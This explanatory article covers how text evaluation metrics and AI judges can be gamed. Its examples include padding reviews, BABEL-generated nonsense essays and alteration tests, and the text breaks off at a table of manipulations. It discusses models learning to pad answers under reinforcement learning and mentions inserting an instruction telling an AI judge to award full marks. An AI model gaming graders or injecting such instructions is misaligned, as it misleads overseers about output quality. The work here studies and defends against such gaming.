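# Strategic alignment of text evaluation metrics: testing whether a score can be raised without adding information

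## What it means for a metric to resist gaming

A text evaluation metric is a rule that gives a score to a piece of writing, such as a summary, an answer to a question or a review. Developers of language software use these scores in place of human ratings, which cost more and take longer to collect. A metric resists gaming if rewriting a text without adding information relevant to the task does not raise its score.

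Suppose someone adds this sentence to the start of one section of a referee's review of a scientific paper: "This section provides an overview of the key contributions, methodologies, and findings". The sentence would fit a review of any paper, so an editor learns nothing from it. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, added sentences like this to 300 conference reviews, along with a one-line summary of points each review already made. They had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, score every review before and after the additions. The padded reviews scored higher on average.

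Human evaluators also reward padding. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, ran a randomised trial at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. They lengthened ten reviews by hand, from an average of 268 words to 755, by repeating headings, summaries and the paper's own abstract. Each of 458 evaluators saw either the short or the long version of one review. The long versions scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also scored 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale for covering everything a review should, although they covered nothing that the short versions left out. Because the trial used only ten reviews, the size of the effect may not carry over to other texts. Its direction still matters because developers check metrics against human ratings, and a metric that reproduced these evaluators' ratings perfectly would also reward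 padding.

### Candidates, references and metrics

The candidate is the text that receives the score. The reference is another text on the same task, with which the metric compares the candidate. Sometimes the reference is a trusted answer, say a professional translation. Often it is only another person's attempt: one referee's report can serve as the reference for a second referee's report on the same paper, with no presumption that either is right. In symbols, a metric is a function S(x, y) that takes a candidate x and a reference y and returns a number. (Some metrics do without the reference. GPT-4o, in the experiment above, read the paper and the review and nothing else.)

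The oldest metrics still in wide use, such as BLEU (2002, for machine translation) and ROUGE (2004, for summaries), count the words a text shares with a reference. Sai, Mohankumar and Khapra (2020) show what these counts can miss in *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems*. In their example, the reference translation of a French sentence calls the grapefruit "my most loved fruit". A candidate that only changes "loved" to "expensive" is wrong, but it shares more words with the reference than the correct translation "Grapefruit is my favorite fruit".

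BERTScore, from 2019, partly addresses this. A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and words with related uses tend to get similar lists. BERTScore measures how similar the candidate's embeddings are to the reference's, so "favorite" can get credit as a match for "loved".

An AI judge is a language model prompted to rate a candidate directly. In the padding experiment, the judge was GPT-4o, which was instructed to give a score from 0 to 10 using the criteria Goldberg and colleagues had given their human evaluators: understanding, coverage, substantiation and constructiveness. Other AI judges are also given a reference.

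Metrics based on mutual information estimate how much information the candidate gives about the reference, so a sentence that would fit any paper should score close to zero.

### Two kinds of alignment

*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two desirable properties of a metric. A metric has statistical alignment if its scores correlate with human ratings on unaltered texts. It has strategic alignment if its scores respond properly when someone alters the text. The definition of strategic alignment has two parts.

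A degradation removes or corrupts task-relevant information, for example by deleting every other sentence of a review, and should lower the score. A manipulation is an alteration meant to raise the score without adding task-relevant information, such as padding the text or rewriting every claim in a more confident tone. It should not raise the score, but it may lower it, since some manipulations lose a little content. Both requirements apply to averages over many texts. If D is a degradation and M a manipulation, the average of S(D(x), y) must be lower than the average of S(x, y), while the average of S(M(x), y) must be no higher than the average of S(x, y).

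Xu and colleagues connect the two halves by arguing that writers are tempted to degrade a text when they expect the same credit for less work, and to manipulate it when they have noticed what the metric favours.

The definition requires a metric both to resist manipulation and to be sensitive to degradation. A metric that gives every text a 5 meets only the first requirement. No manipulation can raise its score, but no degradation can lower it either, so a writer could submit a blank page and still get a 5. A word counter has the opposite fault. Its score drops when half the sentences are deleted, as it should, but rises when filler is added. The word counter might even do fairly well on statistical alignment, since length and quality do seem to be correlated in practice. *On the peer review reports* (2023), a study using data from Publons, a service that records referees' work, found that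 papers with longer referee reports tended to collect more citations.

Checking a metric against human ratings does not make the degradation half redundant. Such a check would expose the constant metric, because a number that never varies cannot correlate with anything, but it can miss other metrics that can be gamed. A correlation covers only the texts that people happened to write, so it does not show the effect of shortcuts that none of them took. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4o's scores agreed with an instructor's grades for student reviews better than any rival metric's did, yet on conference reviews it gave higher scores to substitutes that another model had written from the paper's abstract alone.

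A metric can resist gaming and still respond to effort. *Strategic Evaluation* (Laufer, Levy et al., 2023) illustrates the usual distinction between kinds of effort with a student who faces an exam. She can study the material or spend the time perfecting her test-taking technique. Both may raise her mark, but only studying improves what the exam is meant to measure. Similarly, a strategically aligned metric should go up when a reviewer rereads the paper and finds a real flaw.

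Whether a higher score counts as gaming depends on what someone decides is relevant to the task. Xu and colleagues aim at informativeness and leave style aside, so they count it as a failure of the metric if a cleaner rewrite of the same content scores higher. This is reasonable for peer review but would be strange for a speech, where clear and attractive prose is part of the job. Laufer and colleagues also consider cases in which the evaluator tests for the wrong thing altogether. In their example, a law graduate takes golf lessons because elite firms look for applicants who fit in. She is gaming the interview, but the interview is largely at fault. A test of strategic alignment takes the notion of relevant information as given, so a metric can pass it while measuring something that nobody should want.

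### Why the question became pressing

For years the main complaint about automatic metrics was that they measured quality badly. Sai and colleagues recount that the field settled for BLEU and its relatives because teams could not wait several days for human ratings after every small change to a system. Researchers kept using these metrics even as study after study found that they tracked human judgement poorly. Sai and colleagues count about ten automatic metrics in use between 2002 and 2014, and at least 36 new ones from 2015 to 2020. Most of the work on new metrics aimed to improve agreement with human judgement.

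Gaming matters more when people use scores to make decisions. Scores help users choose among models, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, already held more than 900,000 in 2024. A developer can also have a system write several answers and keep the ones that score highest. Most importantly, scores are now used to train the systems they measure. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. If padding raises the score, the model learns to pad its answers, even if nobody intends it to. Goldberg and colleagues cite several studies in which AI judges strongly favoured longer answers, and note that training on such judgements can lead models to write longer answers. Xu and colleagues argue that a metric needs more than correlation because scores are now used to optimise systems as well as measure them.

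The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In its popular form, the law says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, the length of a referee report may well be a fair sign of care, but not if referees are paid by the word.

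### Where the two terms come from

Economists and computer scientists had already faced this problem with people instead of language models. In the field of information elicitation, they design payments that reward honest and informative reports the most.

The simplest case is one in which the truth eventually becomes known. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70 per cent, and she announces a probability q. If she is paid q when it rains and 1 − q when it stays dry, her expected payment is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q). This grows with q, so she does best to announce that rain is certain, which earns her an expected 0.70, against 0.58 for her honest figure. If she is instead paid 1 − (1 − q)² when it rains and 1 − q² when it stays dry, her expected payment peaks at 0.79 when q = 0.7, while a claim of certainty still earns only 0.70. A payment rule under which forecasters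 expect to earn the most by saying what they believe is called a proper scoring rule.

Proper scoring rules score a prediction against an observed outcome, such as the next day's weather. No such outcome settles whether a restaurant is good or a paper deserves publication. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction for such questions in 2005, and *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works. Each participant privately judges the item "good" or "bad" and submits a report. The organiser uses that report, and knowledge of how participants' opinions are usually related, to compute the probability that another participant will report "good". The organiser then uses a proper scoring rule to pay the first participant according to how well that prediction matches the other's report.

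Some invented numbers show why a truthful report earns a higher expected score. Suppose a diner who liked a restaurant has a 70 per cent chance of meeting another who reports "good", and a diner who disliked it has a 40 per cent chance. Our diner liked it. If she says so, the organiser predicts 70 per cent, which is correct, and her expected score under the quadratic rule above is 0.79. If she lies, the organiser predicts 40 per cent and her expected score is 0.70. The organiser scores her against the other diner's report, so nobody needs to know whether the restaurant was good.

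The argument assumes that the other diners are honest. If they all agree to report "good" regardless, the prediction stays at 70 per cent, it comes true every time, and each of them collects 0.91. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, treat such collusion as one of the field's main challenges, along with careless answers from people who want only the reward. (Paying a flat fee for every answer is like using a metric that always returns 5.) They proposed paying each person according to the mutual information between her answers and a peer's over many questions. Reworking honest answers cannot increase this quantity. People who say "good" every time earn nothing, because an answer that never varies provides no information about anyone else's.

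Lu and colleagues extended peer prediction from one-word reports to written reviews, using a language model to estimate how well one review predicts another. Xu and colleagues (2024) then used the same method to score language models rather than to pay people.

Theorists of peer prediction proved that honest reporting paid best on average, but they seldom asked whether an individual payment reflected the quality of an individual report. This gap is roughly the reverse of the one in text evaluation. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2021) named the missing property measurement integrity and studied it alongside robustness against strategic reporting. The paper gives the example of a student who gets an A with 80 per cent probability and an F with 20 per cent, which is not the same as getting a B. In experiments with simulated students and with real peer grades,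 the published payment schemes mostly measured quality poorly compared with simple baselines, and the schemes that measured it best were highly vulnerable to gaming. The trade-off does not seem unavoidable, since adding a statistical model of the graders improved some schemes on both counts. Still, it gave good reason to test the two properties separately, as Xu and colleagues do for text metrics under the names statistical and strategic alignment.

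### What falls outside

A score can also rise undeservedly when nobody has altered the text. In data contamination, a model's training data already contain information about the test, and the remedy is to test on new material, such as papers published after training ended. Tampering with the scoring software, for instance by editing the file that stores the scores, is a computer security problem. Strategic alignment covers neither, because it concerns only how changes to the candidate text affect its score. It does cover inserting an instruction to the AI judge to award full marks, since the instruction is part of the text and adds no information about the task.

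## Measuring agreement with human raters, and what it cannot show

Developers usually check statistical alignment first. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia et al., 2025) found that most text metrics were introduced with evidence that they correlate with human judgement on some task. The check needs only a set of texts, with the metric's scores and human ratings for each.

### Computing the correlation

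The developer starts with unaltered candidates. Several people rate each one, and the developer averages their ratings into a single human score. The metric then scores the same candidates. Human scores might run from 1 to 5 and the metric's from 0 to 1, so comparing ranks is convenient. The developer ranks the candidates once by human score and once by metric score, then measures how similar the two rankings are.

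Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, is the usual measure. If no candidates tie, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of candidates and d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks. It equals 1 when the two orders match exactly, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. (Tied candidates each get the average of the ranks they occupy, and ρ is then the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two lists of ranks.)

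Suppose two people rate five summaries, and a metric scores them too. The numbers here are invented.

| Summary | Ratings | Average | Human rank | Metric score | Metric rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5 | 5.0 | 1 | 0.74 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 4, 5 | 4.5 | 2 | 0.52 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 4, 3 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.81 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 2, 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 0.60 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 5 | 0.33 | 5 | 0 |

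The last column adds up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. The metric ranks the worst summary last but the third-best one first. ρ depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still be 0.5 if the metric gave every summary 10 more points.

Averaging the raters matters because single ratings are noisy. Besides their padding trial, Goldberg and colleagues studied ordinary ratings of unaltered NeurIPS reviews. When two evaluators had both rated the same two reviews, they disagreed about which was better roughly 30 per cent of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Goldberg and colleagues also modelled each rating as the sum of the review's quality, the evaluator's general leniency, and a one-off error. Among evaluators who had not handled the paper, the variance of leniency was about 0.44 times that of quality, and the variance of the one-off error was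 1.47 times. Given these variances, a metric that measured quality perfectly would correlate at only about 0.59 with one evaluator's ratings, about 0.78 with the average of three evaluators, and 0.92 with the average of ten. A low correlation may therefore reflect too few raters as much as a bad metric.

Developers sometimes average the metric scores and human ratings for each system, then correlate the averages across systems. This measures how well the metric ranks systems, not how well it ranks individual texts. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) surveys evidence that BLEU and similar metrics can help to rank translation systems while doing poorly on single texts. Someone who wants to game a metric works on single texts, so the correlation across texts is the relevant one here.

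### How ordinary metrics and AI judges compare

Xu and colleagues (2026) computed Spearman correlations between metric scores and human ratings on four datasets. Peer Grading-WH and Peer Grading-XLSK contain 534 and 165 student peer reviews. The other two samples are 800 summaries from SummEval and 400 machine-written answers to medical questions from MedAESQA. The study compared three older metrics with four AI judges, each of which was given the candidate text and a reference. ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE, measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

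| Metric | Peer Grading-WH | Peer Grading-XLSK | SummEval | MedAESQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | −0.24 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| BLEU | −0.33 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| BERTScore | −0.13 | −0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Judge: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Judge: GPT-5 mini | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Judge: GPT-4o mini | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.21 |

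On every dataset, the weakest judge agreed with people better than the best older metric did. The best judge also beat every metric based on mutual information. Each of the three older metrics correlated negatively with human ratings on at least one dataset, so it tended to give higher scores there to the reviews that people rated lower. Xu and colleagues conclude that shared words and similar embeddings are not enough for judging long, subjective texts.

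The judges' correlations with human ratings are moderate and vary a lot by task, ranging from 0.46 to 0.63 on peer reviews and from 0.21 to 0.32 on medical answers. Some of the differences between judges may be noise. Xu and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but with 165 independent reviews, a correlation of 0.63 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.72.

In the SummEval column, Xu and colleagues report the average correlation across the several dimensions on which human raters scored the summaries. This average can hide large differences between dimensions. Gehrmann and colleagues cite an analysis of an older set of summaries in which ratings for language quality and for coverage of the source were almost unrelated, so a metric could track one and ignore the other.

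A developer cannot assume that a correlation will carry over to a new task. Oliva and colleagues describe one study in which the most popular version of ROUGE was the weakest on a set of news summaries, and another in which it was the best on a different dataset. They also found that AI judges were inconsistent across tasks. It is safer to collect some human ratings on the task where the metric will be used.

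Still, a developer with only this table would choose an AI judge, and that would be reasonable for ranking texts whose writers know nothing about the metric.

### Why a well-correlated metric can still be easy to game

Consider an invented metric that measures quality perfectly, except that it also gives half a point for every extra hundred words:

score = quality + 0.5 × length.

Length here is measured in hundreds of words. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 across the test texts, length has a standard deviation of 0.5 (50 words), and the two are uncorrelated, then the length term has a standard deviation of 0.25. The variance of the score is 1 + 0.25² = 1.0625, and its Pearson correlation with quality is 1/√1.0625, or about 0.97. Spearman's correlation is nearly the same if quality and length are normally distributed. The correlations in the table above are all much lower.

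Now a writer adds 400 words of filler, which is less than Goldberg and colleagues added to their average review. The score rises by 2 points, which equals two standard deviations of quality. If the text was average before, it now scores higher than about 97 per cent of the others.

The correlation did not reveal this because the test texts were all about the same length. How much a flaw lowers the correlation depends on its size and on how much the relevant feature varies in the sample. A writer who wants a higher score can go outside the sample's range. The 400 extra words amount to eight standard deviations of length, so the sample contained nothing like the padded text.

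Repeating the check once people have started padding may not reveal the problem. If one text in a hundred has the 400 extra words, the correlation with quality falls only to about 0.95, which is unlikely to alarm the developer. If half of the writers pad, regardless of how good their texts are, it falls to about 0.70, and the developer would surely notice. But if every writer pads by the same amount, every score rises by 2 points, the ranking stays the same, and the correlation returns to exactly 0.97. This last case is the most worrying when developers train a model on the metric, because the model may learn to pad all of its answers. The average score would then rise while quality stayed the same, and a rank correlation does not measure changes in the average.

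A low correlation does not show that a metric is easy to game, either. If a metric returned quality plus a random error with twice the standard deviation of quality, its correlation with quality would be about 0.45, which is what Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved on SummEval. Padding would not raise the score on average, because nothing in the formula depends on it. Although the score for any single text would be unreliable, the metric would be safe to optimise over many texts.

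### Human ratings can be gamed too

The padding trial at NeurIPS suggests that human ratings reflect more than quality, contrary to what the example has assumed so far. Authors at CVPR 2012, a computer-vision conference, had found longer reviews slightly more helpful, but those reviews may really have been better. Partly to resolve this ambiguity, Goldberg and colleagues had people rate the same review at two different lengths.

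The evaluators had the paper but had not seen the original review, and they were not told that the experiment was about length. A randomly chosen rating of a review's long version was higher than a randomly chosen rating of its short version 64 per cent of the time, counting ties as half (95 per cent interval 60 to 69). The padding also raised ratings for understanding of the paper, support for the claims made, and constructiveness by 0.25 to 0.37 points on five-point scales. Experience may have reduced the effect slightly. Meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviews of many papers, rated the long versions 0.39 points higher on the seven-point scale for overall quality, compared with 0.58 for ordinary reviewers, but the difference is uncertain because there were only 124 meta-reviewers.

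The evaluators were volunteers who knew they were in an experiment, and nothing depended on their ratings. People might read more carefully if a prize or a promotion were at stake, or if they knew that reviewers were padding their reviews.

Using more raters would not solve the problem. Averaging removes the errors that differ from one person to the next, but it leaves those that people share. An average of about 23 people rated each version of each review, and the padded versions still received higher scores.

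This shared error can lead a developer to choose the wrong metric. If the human raters in the invented example also gave half a point for every extra hundred words, the metric with the length term would correlate perfectly with their scores, at 1.00, while a metric that measured only quality would reach 0.97. A developer who chose by correlation would pick the metric that rewards padding.

Raters can be swayed by a favourable verdict as well as by length. Goldberg and colleagues also compared how authors rated the reviews of their own papers. They matched reviews recommending acceptance with reviews of the same paper recommending rejection, choosing pairs that were similar in length and that other evaluators had rated about equally. Across 418 such pairs, authors rated the favourable review 1.4 points higher on the seven-point scale. A metric tuned to agree with authors would probably reward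 praise.

*Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) uses length as a quick measure of a review's quality, but warns that padding can inflate this measure just as it misleads people. It therefore also counts the separate points in a review's summary, strengths and weaknesses, grouping sentences about similar issues.

### Essay-scoring software and generated nonsense

Automated essay scoring is probably the longest-running example of a metric that agreed with human graders and still gave high marks to worthless text. Ellis Page, who developed the first such system in the 1960s, distinguished between the qualities a grader cares about, such as apt choice of words, and features a computer can count, such as the share of words missing from a list of common ones. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, argues that the field has not really moved beyond estimating the first from the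 second. He compares this to judging how well-read people are by the bookshelves in their house, which usually works but can be fooled by anyone who buys books just to fill the shelves.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school, scores essays with software called e-rater. According to *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018), e-rater extracts features such as the number of grammar errors, the variety of sentences, and the length and rarity of the words, then combines them into a predicted score using linear regression. Perelman explains that developers take large collections of essays that people have already graded and choose the weights that match the human scores as closely as possible, so the system is built to agree with human graders.

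Such systems did well by that standard. An opinion piece in Education Week (2014) recalled the excitement in 2012 over a demonstration that computer scores aligned reasonably well with those of human graders. A 2012 study by Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner was widely publicized for claiming that software was as accurate as human readers. Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, argues that the data do not support this claim, partly because half of the writing samples were one-paragraph answers rather than essays. ETS also had evidence beyond agreement with human raters. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2000), in *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring*, compared both kinds of score with signs of writing skill from outside the test and found modest correlations that were reasonably similar for people and software.

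ETS researchers were also early to test whether people could fool e-rater. For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited experts in writing, language technology and related fields to write essays that e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved. Human graders then scored the same essays. Cahill and colleagues report that it was easier to trick e-rater into giving too high a score than too low a one, and that repeating the same paragraphs was enough to get too high a score. Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater might fail if it were the only scorer in a high-stakes exam.

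In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator, a program that turns one to three keywords into an essay of fluent nonsense. It took them four weeks, and they worked largely from published descriptions of what e-rater measures. Perelman then paid to submit 38 generated essays to an official practice site for the GRE, where e-rater scored them on a scale of 1 to 6. None got less than 4, and 16 got the top score. One of those 16 contains the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Length seems to have helped, since 14 of the 16 had between 950 and 999 words, just under the site's limit. He made them that long by shuffling together the paragraphs of two essays on the same keywords.

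Cahill and colleagues at ETS repeated the experiment on a much larger scale, generating 106,239 BABEL essays for 100 real exam questions. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. A 2016 version with extra features, including one for coherence, gave somewhat lower scores, but the researchers acknowledge that these were still much higher than the essays deserved.

Their explanation has the same form as the length example. The vocabulary of the BABEL essays was so unusual that its values did not overlap with those of real essays. Human readers would find such writing bizarre, but they suggest that e-rater uses only the value of each feature and does not check whether any normal essay has such a value. Rare words had been a sign of good writing among the essays that people graded, so e-rater gave more points to essays with more rare words.

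They then trained a classifier to tell BABEL essays from real ones. It made no mistakes on 41,260 essays held out from training. They also ran it on 434,656 essays from actual exams to check whether it would wrongly flag honest students' work. It flagged fewer than a hundred, and human graders had given all but one of these either the lowest score or no valid score.

ETS has other good points in its defence. In exams such as the GRE, an essay goes to further human graders if e-rater's score is far from the first human grader's, and ETS then typically discards e-rater's score. A BABEL essay would therefore be unlikely to get its 5 in the real exam. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014), a later chapter with the same name as the 2001 study, reports that after that study ETS also made e-rater flag repetitive essays and send them straight to human graders. Human graders are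 also an imperfect standard. ETS (2013) notes, for example, that their criteria can drift over time.

Perelman replies that the detector solves a problem that does not exist, because no student could run BABEL in an exam hall. He built BABEL to expose what e-rater rewards, and students can exploit that by writing at length and memorising rare words. The evidence on how well this would work is mixed. In a 2014 ETS study, researchers replaced up to 5 per cent of the words in GRE essays with longer and rarer synonyms, and 80 to 90 per cent of the scores did not change. Perelman points out that 5 per cent is only ten words in a 200-word essay. Cahill and colleagues themselves describe BABEL as an extreme case and say that their work deals with just one kind of gaming. They say that usually someone discovers a trick and the developers then find a way to block it.

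Some students may already have been using a subtler trick. Perelman quotes a 2012 report in which ETS researchers found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China over half a point higher, on average, than human graders did. One explanation they suggested was that coaching schools had students memorise long passages to reproduce in the exam. Human graders might notice that such a passage was somewhat off topic, while e-rater would give it credit for being grammatical and well organised. A detector trained to recognise gibberish would probably not flag it.

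## Writing altered texts that remove information or add none

To test strategic alignment, a developer alters each candidate text and compares the scores of the original and altered versions. She first has to decide which information is relevant to the task, because the same edit can be a degradation, a manipulation or a real improvement depending on that decision.

### Deciding what is relevant

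Take this invented review of an invented paper:

> The paper trains a model to predict hospital readmissions from discharge notes. It is faster than earlier models, as the authors report. The test patients come from the same ward as the training patients, so the accuracy figures may not hold elsewhere. I recommend rejection until the authors test it at a second hospital.

Xu and colleagues (2024) describe a peer review as having several layers of information. Language style is the most superficial, followed by the paper's topic and then the judgements. They divide the judgements into strengths and weaknesses that the paper's authors state themselves and criticism from the reviewer. In the example, the first sentence conveys only the topic, and anyone could write it after reading the abstract. The second repeats a strength that the authors claim. The third gives the reviewer's own judgement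 and the evidence for it, and the fourth gives the resulting verdict.

Suppose the reviewer adds a fifth sentence: "It also needs less memory, as the authors note." If the developer counts author-stated strengths as relevant, the new sentence is informative and a good metric should raise the score. If she counts only the reviewer's own judgement, the sentence is padding, and a higher score means the metric has failed.

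The choice of what information to count can reverse a ranking. Xu and colleagues had a range of language models review 300 conference papers, and scored each review by how much it revealed about another referee's report on the same paper. They computed one score that counted everything, a second that gave no credit for what the abstract already revealed, and a third that also gave no credit for strengths and weaknesses the authors had stated themselves. Several large models beat the average human reviewer on the first two scores, but human reviewers scored highest on the third. Xu and colleagues suspect that strong models reliably repeat what authors say about their own work, while people leave it out to save effort. They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits the reversal well.

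The choice should depend on who will read the text and what they already have. An editor has the abstract, so she learns nothing from the first sentence of the example. A student deciding which papers to read might find it the most useful of the four. Needs differ even more between tasks. Sai and colleagues explain that a translation should contain everything in the source and no additional details, a generated exam question must be answerable from its passage, and a dialogue system with a practical goal must help the user reach it. An extra fact could therefore improve an answer to a medical question but would be an error in a translation.

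A detail can be true and specific to the task but useless to the reader. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) describe a writer who packs in as much detail from the source as possible, whether or not it helps anyone. This makes the text overlap more with other texts about the same source, and Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that their guarantee against gaming does not cover this strategy. For example, a reviewer could copy out the size of every dataset in a paper, which would add information about the paper but hardly any that an editor could use.

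A developer can judge score increases more fairly if she writes down what the reader needs (for an editor, say, the flaws, the evidence for them and a verdict) before she makes any altered texts. If she waits until she has seen the scores, she will be tempted to decide that an embarrassing increase was deserved.

### Gaming, improvement and the dispute over clarity

Strategic classification is the study of how people respond when a known rule decides something about them. Researchers distinguish gaming from improvement. For example, a student can prepare for an exam by practising test-taking technique, which is gaming, or by studying the material, which is improvement. A reviewer might raise a review's score by the same amount either by finding a mistake in a calculation or by inserting the word "rigorous" in a few places, so a developer can't tell from the size of the increase which one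 the reviewer did. The developer has to know what the reviewer changed and whether it affected what the score is meant to measure.

Rewriting for clarity is the hardest case to classify. Suppose the point about the hospital ward sits in the middle of a long paragraph about typing errors, where an editor with ten minutes may never get to it. Moving it to the top adds no new fact to the review, but the editor learns more from reading it. On this view, the rewrite improves the review and should raise its score.

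Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite reviews. The model could reorganise them but not add facts or change the reviewer's stance. GEM, a metric based on mutual information, scored the rewritten conference reviews slightly higher than the originals. It had not done so in the 2024 study, which used a milder rewrite. Xu and colleagues suggest that the new organisation made it easier for GEM to match the review's points with those in the reference. They count the increase as a failure, though someone who values clarity could count it as a success.

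A metric of informativeness should not reward presentation, because a second score can measure presentation on its own. An editor who sees only a single score that mixes the two cannot tell whether a review describes a serious flaw in clumsy English or is polished but empty. Presentation is also much easier to improve. A language model can tidy up a confusing review in seconds, but tidying will not reveal a flaw that the reviewer never noticed. Robertson and Koyejo take a similar position on the metric they propose, treating it mainly as a signal of how much information a text preserves, for use alongside judgement about the particular field, rather than as a universal measure of quality. Sai and colleagues also recommend evaluating the separate criteria for a task in finer detail.

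This reply works less well when the original is hard to understand. Suppose a reviewer writes, "The model does badly on the second dataset because it is too small." "It" could mean the model or the dataset. A rewriter who changes "it" to "the dataset" has chosen one reading, and if that reading is right, the new version gives the editor information that the old one did not. A rewriter can change the presentation without changing the information only when a careful reader could already work out what the original meant.

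Whether a score should count presentation also depends on its purpose. If the score will be used to train or reward writers, leaving presentation out seems right, because writers will otherwise raise their scores in the easiest way available. If it will be used to choose which of two reviews to show a busy reader, clarity is part of what makes one better.

### Where the alterations come from

Researchers have tested scorers with doctored texts since at least 2001, when experts recruited by Powers and colleagues wrote essays to fool e-rater. The 2020 survey by Sai and colleagues included attempts to measure how well text metrics withstand adversarial changes.

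Robertson and Koyejo covered a wider range of behaviour. They took ten tasks in translation, summarisation and peer review, and wrote about 30 sets of instructions for each. In some sets they told GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to do the task accurately, and in others to give the same content in a different style. They counted both kinds as preserving information. In the rest they told it to distort the content or to make as little effort as possible, which they counted as degrading information. This shows how a metric scores different kinds of writer. However, each text was a fresh attempt at the task, so two texts could differ in ways that the instructions didn't specify. A developer who alters a finished text can be more confident that the alteration caused the change in score.

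Xu and colleagues (2026) combined ten alterations from earlier studies, including that one and their own 2024 work, with two new ones. Six of the twelve are degradations and six are manipulations.

### Six degradations

Here is what each degradation might do to the invented review. An ellipsis marks sentences that stay the same.

| Degradation | The review afterwards |
|---|---|
| Random replacement | The paper proposes a cheaper sensor for finding cracks in bridges. The field trial is convincing, and I recommend acceptance. |
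| Sentence deletion | The paper trains a model to predict hospital readmissions from discharge notes. The test patients come from the same ward as the training patients, so the accuracy figures may not hold elsewhere. |
| Deletion and completion | The paper trains a model to predict hospital readmissions from discharge notes. Such predictions are of practical interest. The test patients come from the same ward as the training patients, so the accuracy figures may not hold elsewhere. The authors may wish to reflect on this. |
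| Surface report | The paper presents a fast model for predicting hospital readmissions. The problem is important and the speed is a clear strength. The evaluation may be too narrow. I lean towards acceptance. |
| Ultra-concise compression | Reject: tested on one ward. |
| Opinion flip | … The test patients come from the same ward as the training patients, so the accuracy figures should hold elsewhere. I recommend acceptance without a test at a second hospital. |

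**Random replacement** swaps the candidate for a text about a different task of the same kind. The new text may be excellent, but it doesn't address the original task. A metric that mostly responds to fluent writing, or to phrases that occur in every review, will give it about the same score. This is the crudest of the six alterations, and a metric that fails this test is unlikely to pass the others.

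**Sentence deletion** removes every other sentence but keeps the headings and the order, to imitate a writer who does half the work. In the 2024 version, Xu and colleagues kept only the odd-numbered sentences of each section. They treated full stops, question marks, exclamation marks and line breaks as the ends of sentences, so the full stop in "et al." presumably sometimes counted as one too.

Because deletion makes a text shorter, a metric could pass the test simply by scoring longer texts higher. **Deletion and completion** prevents this by marking each gap and having a helper model fill it using only the remaining text. In 2024 the helper was GPT-4o, which was instructed to insert sentences that contribute no significant information, match the style and do not contradict the rest. The result is about as long as the original and looks complete, so to pass, the metric has to respond to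 what the sentences convey.

A **surface report** imitates the work of someone who has not done the reading. A helper model writes it from a small part of the source, such as the abstract of a paper or the headline and first paragraph of a news story. For their 2024 version, Xu and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, only the abstract and asked for at least four reasons to accept the paper and four to reject it, each with detailed arguments and evidence from the paper. The model almost certainly had to invent some of this. They used a different model from the one that had filled the gaps, so that a fall in score would not merely reflect one model's writing style.

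**Ultra-concise compression** summarises the candidate under a severe length limit, for example a tenth of the original, so the summary must omit the evidence and caveats. For the invented review, which has 54 words, that limit is five words. A metric that measures only the gist, or that penalises mistakes without rewarding coverage, could score the short version as highly as the long one.

**Opinion flip** reverses the verdict and keeps as much of the structure and vocabulary as possible. Only a few words of the example change, which barely affects a metric that counts shared words, even though an editor who followed the new version would do the opposite of what the reviewer advised. The flip corrupts information without removing it, because an editor who knew that someone had reversed every verdict could reverse them all back. Since the editor does not know this, the review is worse for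 her than having none.

### Six manipulations

The same review might read like this after each manipulation.

| Manipulation | The review afterwards |
|---|---|
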